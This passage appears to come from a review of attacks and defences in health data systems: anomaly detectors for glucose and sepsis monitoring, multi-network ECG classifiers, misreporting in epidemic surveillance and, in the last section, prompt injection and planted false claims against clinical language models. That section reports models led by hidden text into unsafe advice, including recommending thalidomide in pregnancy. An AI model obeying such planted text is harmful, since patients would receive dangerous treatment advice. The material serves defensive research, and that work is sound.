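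Compared with training on unaltered data from all patients, ROAST raised recall (the share of attacked readings that a detector flags) by an average of 16.2% under the black-box attack. Under the white-box attack, recall rose by 9.90% with the nearest-neighbour detector and did not change with MAD-GAN. It rose by 1.88% with One-Class SVM, but that gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.373). The average gain across the three detectors was 3.93%, or 5.89% without MAD-GAN.

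These gains are relative, not in percentage points. The paper describes a fall in precision from about 0.594 to 0.565, or 2.9 percentage points, as 4.97%. A 16.2% gain would therefore raise a recall of 60% to about 70%, not 76%.

Much of the 16.2% average gain in recall also comes from one result, the 89.8% gain for One-Class SVM on the mortality data. If that average covers all nine combinations of detector and data set, the other eight gained about 7% on average. Still, the choice of patients seemed to matter. In the 2025 glucose experiments, training on the three least susceptible patients gave higher recall than training on three random ones, averaged over ten draws.

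MAD-GAN's recall on the glucose data was already 1, so it could not improve. In the 2025 study, MAD-GAN's precision was also about the same whichever patients it trained on. A detector that flagged every reading would show the same pattern, and the published figures don't include the false-positive rate, which would show whether MAD-GAN was doing this.

Under the black-box attack, precision fell in only one of the nine combinations, the nearest-neighbour detector on glucose data. Under the white-box attack, the same detector's precision fell much further, from 0.60 to 0.39. If the old version, with a precision of 0.60, caught 100 attacked readings, it would also have raised about 67 false alarms. The new version, at 0.39, would catch 110 but raise about 170 false alarms.

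ROAST cut training time by 88.3% on average, because it discards most of the data. That figure leaves out the one-time work of simulating attacks and grouping patients. Multiplying the published times per patient by the number of patients gives these totals:

| Data set | One-time set-up | Saved per training run, One-Class SVM | Saved per training run, MAD-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| OhioT1DM | 5.1 hours | 7 minutes | 22 minutes |
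| MIMIC | 10.7 hours | 5.4 hours | 2.8 hours |
| PhysioNet CinC | 40 hours | 13.9 hours | 20 minutes |

On the mortality data, ROAST saves enough training time to make up for its set-up time within two to four training runs. On the glucose data, this takes about 14 runs with MAD-GAN and 41 with One-Class SVM. Patients' conditions change, so a hospital would have to update their profiles from time to time. If that meant simulating the attacks again before every run, ROAST would take longer overall than ordinary training on the glucose data.

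None of this affects how quickly a patient gets an answer. Elnawawy and colleagues don't report the detectors' latency, but it is probably short compared with the five minutes between glucose readings. The nearest-neighbour detector does most of its computation at prediction time, when it searches its stored readings, so a smaller training set should make it faster.

### Why most alarms would be false

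Suppose attackers alter 10 of 10,000 readings, and a detector has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 2% of unaltered readings. It catches 9 of the 10 altered readings but also flags about 200 of the 9,990 unaltered ones. Only 9 of its roughly 209 alarms, or about 4%, are real.

Better recall would barely increase the share of alarms that are real. A detector that caught all 10 attacks would still raise 200 false alarms, so only about 5% of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.09%.

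If a detector's precision stays the same while its recall rises by 16.2%, the number of false alarms also rises by 16.2%. A detector that raised 172 false alarms per 10,000 readings would then raise 200.

Precision in an experiment also depends on how many of the test readings the researchers attacked. With ROAST, the nearest-neighbour detector had a precision of 0.565 on glucose data under the black-box attack, but the paper doesn't give the share of test readings that were attacked. If it was half, only about one in 770 of the detector's alarms would be real in a setting where attackers alter one reading in a thousand. If it was a tenth, about one in 86 would be real.

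The detectors' settings suggest a high false-positive rate. Elnawawy and colleagues set the nearest-neighbour detector to treat half of its training readings as abnormal. The ordinary version trained only on unaltered readings, so it would flag about half of the unaltered readings. A clinic would need a threshold that flags far fewer readings, which would reduce recall.

### False alarms as a delay

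A glucose sensor that measures every five minutes sends 288 readings a day. If screening wrongly flags 2% of genuine readings, the patient gets about six false alarms a day. At the same rate, staff on a 20-bed ward with hourly readings from each patient get about ten a day.

If the system waits for the next glucose reading after each alarm, its response to the flagged reading takes five minutes longer. The delay averages only about six seconds across all readings, because about 98% of them are not delayed. But the flagged readings may come in runs, since glucose can stay high for an hour or more after a meal. A detector that flags high readings could hold back a dozen in a row, just when the patient needs insulin. In the sepsis task, a fast heart rate can be a sign of either the disease or an attack, so the detector may delay the readings of the sickest patients.

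Measuring again may not help, because an attacker who controls the link between the sensor and the app can alter the second reading too. A finger-prick test avoids that link, but it interrupts the patient, and six a day would be a considerable burden.

Elnawawy and colleagues regard a missed attack as much worse than a false alarm. A missed attack could kill the patient, while patients and clinicians already deal with false alarms from glucose sensors and intensive-care monitors and can quickly dismiss them. This is a good reason to accept some false alarms, but patients who see 22 false alarms for every real one may well dismiss the real one too. The researchers note that an altered reading can look reasonable to a patient, especially under time pressure. If patients dismissed half of the real alarms, the system would stop only four or five of the ten attacks, even though the detector's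 recall was 90%. The *ROAST* paper also cites hospital research that links false alarms to slower responses.

An attacker could exploit this by sending obviously strange readings until the patient turned the detector off. The 2025 study mentions that false positives can lead to denial of service, in which an attacker makes a system unusable, but ranks this as less severe than a missed attack.

### The patients missing from the training data

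ROAST discarded 9 of the 12 patients in the glucose data, 93% of those in the mortality data and 72% of those in the sepsis data. Elnawawy and colleagues describe the patients it kept as more typical of normal data, but those patients are a minority in every data set.

Excluding the more susceptible patients from training could help or harm them. Even a detector trained on all patients missed more attacks on those whose glucose was often high. In 2025, Elnawawy and colleagues tested detectors on only the more susceptible patients, whose data had not been used in training. Detection rates were similar to those for the less susceptible patients, so excluding patients from training did not seem to leave them less protected.

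That test covers missed attacks, but false alarms are the greater concern for this group. A detector trained on people with steady glucose may wrongly flag another person's real highs. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of readings from the 3 steady patients and 5% from the 9 patients excluded from training. The overall rate would be 4%, but each excluded patient would get about 14 false alarms a day, while each steady patient would get about 3. Precision averaged over all patients would hide this difference. A hospital should therefore check the false-positive rate separately for people with poorly controlled diabetes before it uses such a detector.

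### What if the attacker knows about the detector?

The recall that Elnawawy and colleagues report depends on the assumption that the attacker doesn't know there is a detector. They did not test an attack designed to evade it, even in the white-box setting.

This assumption is doubtful. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images. The attacker in *ROAST* can also read data on the patient's phone, so they might see which readings trigger a request to measure again. By trying small changes and watching for these requests, the attacker could gradually learn what the detector accepts.

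Two simple attacks would be harder to detect. An attacker could raise the false glucose level by 5 mg/dL at each reading, taking it from 110 to 180 in 70 minutes, no faster than many ordinary rises after a meal. Or the attacker could record the patient's real readings after lunch and send them again at night. Each replayed value would be genuine, so a detector that used only glucose readings would have little evidence of an attack. One that also used data on meals, insulin and the time of day would have a better chance of detecting it.

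A detector can still limit the damage by forcing an attacker to imitate the patient's normal readings. If a patient's glucose rarely exceeds 130 mg/dL, the attacker may be unable to trigger a dangerous dose with such readings. But if it often reaches 250 mg/dL, the attacker can send much higher readings that still look normal. The patients whom ROAST excludes from training may therefore be the hardest to protect from a well-informed attacker.

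In a useful test, the attacker would have a copy of the detector and try to alter readings so that they mislead the prediction model without raising an alarm. Testers would also fix the false-positive rate, at 1% for example, before measuring recall, because a detector could otherwise achieve high recall by flagging nearly everything.

### Three networks for every electrocardiogram

A screening detector causes most of its delay when it raises an alarm. Wiedeman and Wang's *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (2024) presents a defence that instead adds computation to every prediction. The system passes each electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, through three neural networks and averages their predictions. If the predictions conflict, the system can refer the recording to a clinician.

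The same attack can often fool separately trained networks, so Wiedeman and Wang used two methods to make their networks differ. In decorrelation, they trained the networks one after another and penalised each new one if a linear formula could predict its internal features from those of an earlier network, or the earlier network's features from its own. In Fourier partitioning, the first network received the whole signal and the others different frequency bands.

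The system measures disagreement as

uncertainty = entropy of the average answer − average entropy of the individual answers

Entropy is zero when an answer is certain and grows as the probabilities even out. If all three networks give a 60% chance of a normal rhythm, the entropy of their average answer equals the average of their individual entropies. The uncertainty is the difference between the two, so it is zero even though each network's answer is unclear. If two networks give a 100% chance of a normal rhythm and the third gives 0%, the average is 67%. The entropy of that average is 0.64 and the individual entropies are zero, so the uncertainty is 0.64.

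Wiedeman and Wang tested this on single-lead recordings with four classes and 12-lead recordings with nine. The accuracies under attack reported below are for PGD attacks at the second-lowest of four strengths.

| Three-network system | Single-lead, clean | Single-lead, attacked | 12-lead, clean | 12-lead, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.82% | 2.81% | 80.28% | 13.46% |
| Decorrelation and partitioning | 85.58% | 5.63% | 80.28% | 8.76% |
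| Adversarial training | 83.35% | 53.34% | 58.37% | 21.75% |

Making the networks differ from one another preserved their accuracy on clean recordings, whereas adversarial training lowered it by 22 points for 12-lead recordings. The more varied networks still got nearly every attacked recording wrong, but they marked more of their wrong answers as uncertain than ordinary networks did. Averaged over all possible uncertainty thresholds, they marked 68% of wrong answers on attacked single-lead recordings, compared with 16% for ordinary networks, and 65% compared with 27% on attacked 12-lead recordings.

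This benefit comes with more false alarms. Wiedeman and Wang don't report how many correct answers the system marks as uncertain, but their other figures allow an estimate. On clean 12-lead recordings, the share of correct answers marked as uncertain rises from about 10% with ordinary networks to about 20% with the varied ones, averaged over the same thresholds. On single-lead recordings, it rises from about 5% to 9%. Accuracy on clean recordings is the same or better, but clinicians would have more correct answers to review.

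How worthwhile it is to screen recordings with varied networks depends on how common attacks are. In one experiment, Wiedeman and Wang attacked half of the recordings and let the system refer its least certain answers to clinicians, whom they assumed to be always right. On 12-lead recordings, the varied networks left the fewest errors. Without attacks, the varied networks did marginally worse than ordinary ones, and most hospitals would be much closer to having no attacks than to having half their recordings attacked.

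Three networks need about three times as much computing as one, even when nobody is attacking. Wiedeman and Wang give no prediction times. The recordings last up to a minute, so a small delay on a hospital computer would hardly matter, especially if the networks ran in parallel. The extra energy could matter more in an implanted recorder that has to work for years. Decorrelation adds only about 10 minutes to the roughly 350 minutes needed to train each network.

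Unlike the *ROAST* attacks, Wiedeman and Wang's attacks used the weights of all three networks. However, they were designed only to make the answers wrong, not to make the networks agree. With nine possible classes, the networks can give different wrong answers, and this disagreement raises the uncertainty and alerts the system. Wiedeman and Wang did not test an attack that pushes all three networks towards the same false diagnosis, which might keep the uncertainty low.

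## False reports in epidemic surveillance

Health authorities track epidemics partly through reports from thousands of people, some of whom have a reason to lie. One false report changes very little, but when many people misreport in the same direction, an authority can believe that an outbreak is ending while it is still growing. In simulations, lying delayed control of an epidemic by 4 to 13 weeks or prevented it altogether. An authority can protect itself by giving less weight to reports that conflict with hospital admissions, but this correction can make its estimates less accurate when the reports are wrong for some other reason. Field studies provide good evidence that people misreport, but the evidence on how to correct for it comes from simulations and recorded data.

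### What surveillance models use

*Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2022) lists the data that forecasters use. Case counts and test results show how fast infections are growing. Online searches and symptom surveys can reveal a rise before patients see a doctor. Reports of vaccination, mask wearing and social contact help a model estimate how easily the disease spreads, and virus genomes show which variants are circulating.

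*Pangolin*, the most popular program for sorting genomes of the COVID-19 virus, assigns each genome to a lineage, or branch of the virus's family tree. Laboratories had submitted nearly two million genomes to its web version by the time *Assignment of epidemiological lineages in an emerging pandemic using the pangolin tool* was published. *Vulnerability of pangolin SARS-CoV-2 lineage assignment to adversarial attack*, by Meiseles, Motro and colleagues, describes an attack on Pangolin's machine-learning method. In 2024, Chang and colleagues called it the only attack on an epidemiological model. A search of one preprint server found no later attack, but it was too limited to settle whether the claim still holds.

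Even without an attack, laboratories must choose between speed and accuracy. Pangolin also offers a slower method, which places each genome on the virus's family tree. *SARS-CoV-2 lineage assignments using phylogenetic placement/UShER* (2024) concluded that this method was better than the fast one.

Technical attacks are probably a smaller problem in surveillance than ordinary dishonesty. An attacker would have to tamper with a great many records to change a national vaccination estimate. In a survey of 10,000 people, one false answer moves the estimate by 0.01 percentage points. But people who face the same fine, or could lose the same kind of job, tend to lie in the same direction without coordinating.

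Surveying more people doesn't correct the bias caused when many respondents tell the same lie. It only reduces the margin of error, to about one percentage point with 10,000 answers, because random mistakes mostly cancel out.

### Masks in Kenya

Kenya made masks compulsory in April 2020 and enforced the rule with harsh fines. *Self-reported vs Directly Observed Face Mask Use in Kenya* (Jakubowski, Egger and colleagues, 2021) compared reported and observed mask use in Ugunja, a subcounty near the Ugandan border. The researchers telephoned 1,960 people and asked about their recent trips to public places. They also sent observers to watch 9,533 people in 71 villages and 10 weekly markets.

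People admitted to not wearing a mask in only 12% of answers. Observers saw that 90% of people had no mask on or near them, and under 5% were wearing one correctly.

Lying explains only part of this gap. The telephone survey and the street observations covered different people, and nearly 70% of those surveyed were women, compared with about 40% of those observed. Most of the people observed were alone, and some may not have thought of walking through their own village as going out in public. The survey also counted anyone who said they "sometimes" wore a mask as a wearer. But the gap was about as large for men as for women, and it remains very large when only "always" answers are counted. About 76% of answers were "always", while only 10% of the people observed had a mask with them at all. On public transport, where forgetting the rule would be hard, 82% of answers were "always", but 75%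 of passengers had no visible mask.

A later study, *Evaluation of a national program to distribute free face masks in Uganda*, found the same pattern. Most people said they always or sometimes wore masks in public, but observers saw about 1% or fewer wearing one correctly, even after the government handed out free masks.

Errors of this size can reverse a forecast. Suppose each infected person would infect 1.5 others if nobody wore a mask, and wearing one halves the number a person infects. If 88% of people wore masks, as the Kenyan answers suggest, each case would lead to 0.84 new ones and the outbreak would shrink. If only 10% did, each case would lead to 1.43 new ones and the outbreak would grow.

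People report vaccination more accurately. *Adversarial Data Modeling in Epidemiology* (Su, Das and colleagues, 2026) puts the error rate at about 5–15% and attributes it to late reports, incomplete registries and misclassified records, all of which can occur without anyone lying.

### A game between the public and the health authority

Su and colleagues model misreporting as a signalling game, in which one side knows something the other doesn't and chooses what to say, and the other decides how far to believe it. Here, a health authority asks people every week whether they are vaccinated and whether they wear a mask. That gives four kinds of true behaviour (both, vaccination only, masks only, or neither) and four possible answers. In the simulations, 30% of people never answer.

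The model assumes that people lie only to look more compliant than they are. A vaccinated person has no reason to claim otherwise. Someone who does neither but claims to do both gains

e^(−a·R_c) · (I_v + I_m)

Here I_v is the benefit of falsely claiming to be vaccinated, such as keeping a job, and I_m is the benefit of falsely claiming to wear a mask, such as avoiding a fine. R_c is the average number of people each infected person infects with current measures in place, so the outbreak grows when R_c is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. The constant a sets how quickly the benefit of lying falls as the epidemic worsens. The idea is that a false vaccination claim is worth less once businesses have closed.

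Su and colleagues set I_v to 1, I_m to 0.5 and a to 0.5. With these values, the lie is worth 0.91 when R_c is 1, but only 0.55 when R_c is 2. People in the model also have an opposing interest in being understood correctly, because an authority with better information can control the disease sooner. This interest has a weight of 0.2. None of the four parameters that determine how tempting it is to lie in the model comes from data, so they can't show how tempting it is in a real town.

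### How the authority discounts a report

The authority can't check individual answers, but it does know how many people are in hospital. If most people say that they are vaccinated and the wards keep filling up, something is wrong with the answers. After receiving a report m, the authority calculates the probability that the person's true behaviour is θ:

P(θ | m) = P(m | θ) · P(θ) · e^(−λ·D(θ)) / Σ

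The terms are as follows:

- P(m | θ) is the probability that a person with behaviour θ gives the answer m. If 40% of unvaccinated people claim to be vaccinated, it is 0.4 for that claim.
- P(θ) is the share of people whom the authority believed to behave this way before it read the reports.
- D(θ) is the expected squared difference between the actual number of people in hospital and the number that the authority's model predicts for behaviour θ.
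- λ sets how strongly the authority penalises that difference.
- Σ is the same product added up over all four behaviours, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If λ is zero, this is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief using new evidence. Suppose the authority believes half the population is vaccinated, that every vaccinated person says so, and that 40% of unvaccinated people falsely claim to be vaccinated. For someone who claims to be vaccinated, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or 71%. Now suppose hospital numbers are much higher than a vaccinated population would produce, so that λ·D is 1 for "vaccinated" and 0 for "unvaccinated". The term for "vaccinated" shrinks from 0.5 to 0.18, and the probability falls to 48%.

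Hospital numbers are totals for the whole population, so they can't show who lied. The discount for false reports therefore applies equally to everyone who gave the same answer, including people who answered honestly.

To use the formula, the authority must also know how often people lie, which P(m | θ) measures. The reporting pattern is given in the simulations, but a real authority would have to estimate it, perhaps by sending out observers as Jakubowski and colleagues did.

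The derivation has a small flaw. Su and colleagues describe an authority that minimises its uncertainty while keeping the hospital error below a limit. Taken literally, that would push the authority towards near-certainty about each person. The formula does follow if the authority instead considers only beliefs that keep the error below the limit and chooses the one closest to the Bayes' rule answer.

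### Three patterns of lying

Su and colleagues compare three outcomes. In the separating outcome, everyone who answers tells the truth, so the answers separate people by their real behaviour. In the pooling outcome, everyone claims full compliance. In the partial-pooling outcome, only some people lie. Formally, everyone who follows neither measure claims to follow both, while people who follow only one exaggerate with probability α.

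The table shows what 100 people would answer if α were 60%. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Behaviour | True number | Answers, separating | Answers, partial pooling | Answers, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated and masked | 40 | 40 | 84 | 100 |
| Vaccinated only | 25 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| Masked only | 15 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| Neither | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

With partial pooling, a claim of full compliance is true in 40 of 84 cases, and the 16 people who admit to a lapse still give the authority useful information. With full pooling, the authority learns nothing from the answers and has to rely on the hospital figures alone.

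The separating outcome is better understood as an ideal than as a prediction. The theorem about it assumes that everyone is honest, but the paper's appendix shows that complete honesty is unstable if lying about masks brings any benefit.

Partial pooling is also fragile. Under the paper's condition and published values, it can exist only if R_c would exceed about 1.8 when everyone lied. Once an outbreak was nearly under control, the rule would predict that everyone lies. Su and colleagues fixed the pattern of lying in advance for each simulation, so the simulations don't include this change.

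### Weeks lost to deception

Each case consisted of 100 simulations of 10,000 people over 26 weeks. Each week, people reported their behaviour, and the authority compared its prediction with the hospital figures and then adjusted its recommendations on vaccination and masks. Control means the first week in which R_c fell below 1, when infections were still occurring but had begun to decline.

| Initial rates | Separating | Partial pooling | Pooling |
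|---|---|---|---|
| Higher: vaccination 15%, masks 15% | Week 5 | Week 9 | Week 18 |
| Lower: vaccination 5%, masks 10% | Week 17 | Week 24 | Not within 26 weeks |

From the better starting position, universal lying delayed control by 13 weeks and partial lying by 4. From lower initial compliance, partial lying delayed it by 7 weeks. Another chart in the paper gives week 22 instead of 24 for what appears to be the same case, so a difference of a week or two means little.

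This delay arises because the authority overestimates how many people are protected. It therefore recommends too little, and the disease keeps spreading until the authority corrects its estimate using the hospital figures. The computation does not contribute to the delay, because the authority updates its beliefs only once a week and, with four behaviours and four answers, the formula takes a few dozen multiplications.

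Some information was still much better than none. When there were no reports and no recommendations, R_c stayed above 1 throughout, whatever the initial rates. Su and colleagues also compared their authority with one that ignored the reports and varied its recommendations at random. With partial pooling and low initial rates, the peak share of people in hospital was 0.37% under the informed policy and 0.58% under the random one. Random recommendations are a weak baseline, however, and the pooling results better show what the hospital figures can achieve alone. In the better starting position, they suggest that half-honest reports bring control nine weeks sooner than hospital figures alone.

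People who don't answer may harm epidemic control more than people who lie for a slightly larger reward. In tests of the separating outcome, a larger share of non-responders worsened the control score by 0.263, equivalent to about seven weeks, while a change in the incentives to lie worsened it by 0.085, or about two weeks. Su and colleagues count silence as deception, so their deception rate is about 30% even when every answer is true. With pooling and low initial rates, the deception rate starts above 80% and falls to about 65%, so lies account for roughly 50 percentage points at first and 35 at the end.

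The exact weeks are not very reliable because the simulated public adopts whatever vaccination and masking levels the authority recommends, and this includes the people who have been lying about both. In Ugunja, fewer than one person in twenty wore a mask correctly, even though masks were required by law and enforced with fines. If real people ignored the recommendations, better information would help the authority much less.

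The published values don't fit the formula for R_c either. They imply that each infected person infects about 2.9 others without any measures. Vaccinating everyone at the stated efficacy of 45% would reduce this only to 1.6, and masks protect only the unvaccinated in the formula. Yet in the simulation with partial pooling, R_c fell below 1 after the informed policy had raised coverage to roughly 60%. The code presumably used different values or also counted immunity from past infection. The ranking of the three outcomes is easier to believe, since an authority with better information should do at least as well as one with worse information.

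### When distrust makes the estimate worse

Su and colleagues tested the method on more realistic data by adding several kinds of false reports to vaccination and hospital records from 52 US jurisdictions over 27 weeks. The table compares their method's error in estimating vaccination with that of the best alternative method.

| Distortion added to the reports | Result |
|---|---|
| Lying that depends on risk | About 72% less error |
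| Persistent lying | About 34% less error |
| Coordinated lying | About 21% less error |
| Random errors that average zero | About the same |
| Bias that drifts over time | Methods using the raw reports did better |

The method works well when people misreport in the structured ways it was designed for, but its added complexity has no clear benefit when errors are random, because there is no systematic pattern to correct.

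Correcting reports for a known bias can make estimates less accurate if the bias changes. Suppose that 60% of people are vaccinated and 70% say they are. A health authority that has learned to subtract 10 points gets the right answer. If people then become more honest and only 62% claim to be vaccinated, the same correction gives 52%, which is wrong by 8 points, while the raw reports are wrong by 2. If the bias had grown instead, the outdated correction would still have been better than none. The effect of the correction therefore depends on which way the bias moves and how fast the authority notices.

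Distrusting reports makes surveillance less accurate when the reports are honest, much as adversarial training makes image models less accurate on clean images. In both cases, the defence discards or discounts information that would have been useful if nobody had manipulated it. A health authority can't easily measure this loss because, unlike the developer of an X-ray model, it has no set of data that it knows to be honest.

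It is still unclear how often real misreporting follows the patterns that suit the method. Su and colleagues invented the distortions in this test, and their other evidence is indirect. They found that a few false posts about COVID-19 accounted for most of the spread of such posts on social media. They also cite a randomised experiment in which prompting people to think about accuracy made them slightly better at telling true headlines from false ones, by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither result shows how people answer a health survey, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern of sharing does not show anyone's intent.

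### Wait for confirmation, or act?

An authority that receives suspicious data can hold them back until hospital admissions confirm them. This protects the estimate but delays the warning. If new infections double every week and confirmation takes two weeks, they will have quadrupled by the time the authority acts.

The simulations understate the difficulty of this problem because they set the number of people in hospital at 5% of those who currently have symptoms, with no delay between the two. Real patients usually reach hospital days after infection, and hospital figures take time to reach the authority. The simulated authority could also tolerate the least lying early in the outbreak, when few people were vaccinated or masked and a prompt response mattered most.

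The effect of distrusting data depends on whether the data are reassuring or alarming. The liars in Su and colleagues' model exaggerate their compliance, which makes the epidemic look less dangerous. An authority that distrusts them will tend to act sooner, and if it is wrong, it will have imposed some unnecessary restrictions. Distrusting a sudden surge in reported symptoms, however, means doing nothing for the moment. A similar choice arises when a detector flags a reading from a patient monitor, but the wait for a second reading is then five minutes or an hour.

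### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known example of a fast surveillance system that made large errors. Google launched it in 2008, using the frequency of 45 search terms to estimate the share of US doctor visits for flu-like illness. Its estimates appeared one to two weeks before the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. In 2009 it missed the first wave of the H1N1 swine flu pandemic. In the 2012–13 season it placed the peak three weeks too late, and at one point its estimate was more than double the CDC's.

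*The Parable of Google Flu* attributes the errors of Google Flu Trends to the way Google built the model and to later changes in the search engine. Google had chosen the search terms from 50 million candidates to match only 1,152 data points, so some of them probably tracked winter rather than flu. Google then began to suggest further searches and to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a cough. These features probably increased the number of flu-related searches without any increase in flu. This drift was unintended, and nobody seems to have manipulated the system, so a method for detecting deliberate false reports would have targeted the wrong problem. The article also warns that manipulation becomes more tempting as such monitoring improves, and notes that political campaigns had already used tricks to make their candidates trend on Twitter.

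Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that critics judged Google Flu Trends too harshly because they compared its estimates with official figures that weren't available at the time. The CDC publishes its first estimate six days after a week ends, when some clinics have yet to report, and the final figure takes at least two or three weeks. An authority that has to decide now can use only the incomplete version. Measured against the final figures, Google's estimates still had 2.5 times the mean squared error of the CDC's first estimates when the 2012–13 season was excluded, and 33 times in that season.

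A model corrected Google's newest estimate using Google's recent estimates and the official figures from the previous three weeks. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first ones and were available about a week earlier. Adding them to forecasts of the next one to four weeks also reduced the error in all but two regions of the country.

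With the correction, an authority can publish the fast estimate at once, adjusted for the source's recent errors, and revise it when slower figures arrive. It therefore doesn't always have to choose between waiting and acting on raw data. The method doesn't depend on knowing why the source is wrong, so in principle it could handle gradual manipulation as well as drift.

Kandula and Shaman tested their correction on archived data in which nobody was trying to defeat it. If fake searches surged suddenly, the correction would have no past errors of that kind to learn from, and the authority would have nothing to check the search-based estimate against until the CDC published its first estimate six days after the end of the week. Until then, the authority could take steps that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as testing more patients for flu, and wait for the official figures before deciding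 whether to close schools.

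## Planted claims in the text that clinical language models read

Language models that advise clinicians read patient records, letters and retrieved documents, so anyone who can add a sentence to that text may be able to change the advice. Filters catch many planted instructions but miss most false medical judgements written like ordinary notes. In *The Model Knows Better* (2026), Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner describe a defence that checks such judgements against the patient's findings. On exam questions, the defence stopped most attacks and barely changed accuracy when there was no attack, but it also deleted true advice, mostly on questions the model could not answer alone. The evidence comes from exam questions, published cases and simulated conversations, not from clinics.

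### Orders hidden in data

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the clinician's question and the patient's record as one stretch of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to follow. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines prompt injection as an attack in which someone supplies input that the model interprets as instructions instead of data. The user may type that input directly. In an indirect injection, the input is in a document or note that the model reads, and the clinician may never see it.

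The South Korean study *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* tested three small commercial models in 216 simulated conversations with patients. Software added hidden text to the patient's message in 108 of the conversations, and the models gave the unsafe advice the attacker wanted in 102 of these (94.4%). They gave unsafe advice in 4 of the 108 conversations without an attack.

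The attacked conversations covered only 12 scenarios, each repeated three times on each model, so counting them overstates their variety. The models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) were also old when the paper appeared in December 2025. The researchers tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 separately, in a single scenario where the attacker tried to make the model recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The attack succeeded in all five attempts on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. These 15 attempts show that stronger models could fail badly, but not how often they would fail in other situations.

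### Why a false judgement is harder to spot

Patient records don't normally tell software what to answer, so a planted instruction to the model stands out. A planted diagnosis or recommendation is harder to spot, because clinicians routinely write both and a false one can have exactly the same form as a true one. Detecting a false one takes medical knowledge and the facts of the case. The model's answer may not look suspicious either. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) point out in *MPIB* that a misled model may still give a polite, well-structured answer that contains the wrong dose.

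In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested 11 configurations of recent models on 10,932 medical questions, with and without a one-sentence false claim supporting a wrong answer. Adding the claim reduced average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. It overturned 51.5% of the answers that had been correct, and 69.5% when the claim appeared to come from an authority such as a guideline.

The models did much better when they also saw a true sentence supporting the right answer, even alongside false sentences supporting every wrong answer. Their accuracy was then 70.5%, although 18.7% of previously correct answers still became wrong. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, because clinicians, clinical students and researchers who reviewed a sample judged the original answer still correct in only 84.3% of items after the false sentence was added.

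### Why several agents make the same mistake

A multi-agent system gives several copies of a language model different clinical roles and has them discuss a case before answering. This could protect against planted text if one agent notices another's mistake. Sakib and colleagues tested two such systems. MDAgents assigns each case to a single clinician agent or a team, depending on the case's complexity, while MedAgents has a group of specialist agents discuss every case until they agree.

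They ran both on Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, which anyone can download, and compared both with a single model. They used MedMisBench, MPIB and 591 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam. On MedQA, each of eight attacks added one passage to the record in favour of a randomly chosen wrong answer. Two attacks used commands and six used persuasion. Attack success is the share of cases in which the system answered correctly without the attack but gave the attacker's answer with it.

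With Qwen, the attacks succeeded in 28.7% of cases against the single model, 26.8% against MDAgents and 21.7% against MedAgents. With Llama, they succeeded more often against MDAgents (60.9%) than against the single model (52.2%).

Discussion helps when agents make different mistakes. If three agents each err in 20% of cases, independently of one another, at least two are wrong in only about 10%. But a planted passage reaches every agent, so it can lead them to the same mistake. In MDAgents with Llama, most of the agents agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five records without an attack and in almost two-thirds with one. Under attack, that wrong answer was nearly always the one the attacker intended.

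Discussion between agents may even spread the error. One attack, a passage that led smoothly from the case to the wrong answer, succeeded in 27.4% of cases against the single Llama model and 49.9% against the team. Sakib and colleagues attribute this to the shared record, but the agents in each system also share an underlying model, and so its weaknesses. They did not test teams built from different models, which might disagree more often.

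### Checking judgements against findings

Models that had followed a planted passage usually rejected it when asked to check it separately. Shown the passage and the patient's findings, the same model called it unsupported in 84–89% of these cases. Sakib and colleagues built their defence on this result. It starts after the system has given its first answer:

1. A small model labels each sentence in the record as a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or a judgement, such as a diagnosis, recommendation or instruction. Mixed and unclear sentences count as judgements.
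2. A larger model reads the judgements and the system's answer. If no judgement supports that answer or rules out an alternative, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model checks every judgement against the findings and its own medical knowledge. It doesn't see the system's answer, and its instructions tell it to ignore who supposedly made each claim.
4. If any judgement fails, the defence deletes it and the system decides again. If all of them pass, the first answer stands.

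In one case, MDAgents correctly recommended zidovudine, an antiviral drug, for a newborn exposed to HIV. After the researchers planted a note citing expert consensus, it recommended only reassurance and follow-up. The check rejected the planted note but kept the true judgement that a detectable viral load put the baby at high risk, and MDAgents then recommended zidovudine again.

On MedQA with MDAgents and Qwen, the defence lowered attack success from 26.8% to 3.7%. Clean accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.0%, or about two questions in 591. Most of the remaining failures came from the third step. In records where the system had followed the planted text, the small model labelled that text as a judgement 97% of the time, the second step sent 96% of the records on for checking, and the third rejected the text in 87%. At these rates, the three steps in sequence would stop about 81% of otherwise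 successful attacks.

The defence worked less well on MPIB, where the systems read retrieved documents and write free-text advice. The share of harmful answers from MDAgents with Qwen fell only from 26.5% to 14.1%. General documents may contain too few facts about a particular patient to check a claim against. Sakib and colleagues also give no rate for the same questions without the planted text, so some of the answers may have been harmful for other reasons.

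A false finding would get past the defence. If an attacker invents a laboratory value, the first step treats it as evidence and the third may use it to approve a false judgement. A hospital would have to catch the false value at its source, as with readings from a patient monitor.

### Extra calls and lost advice

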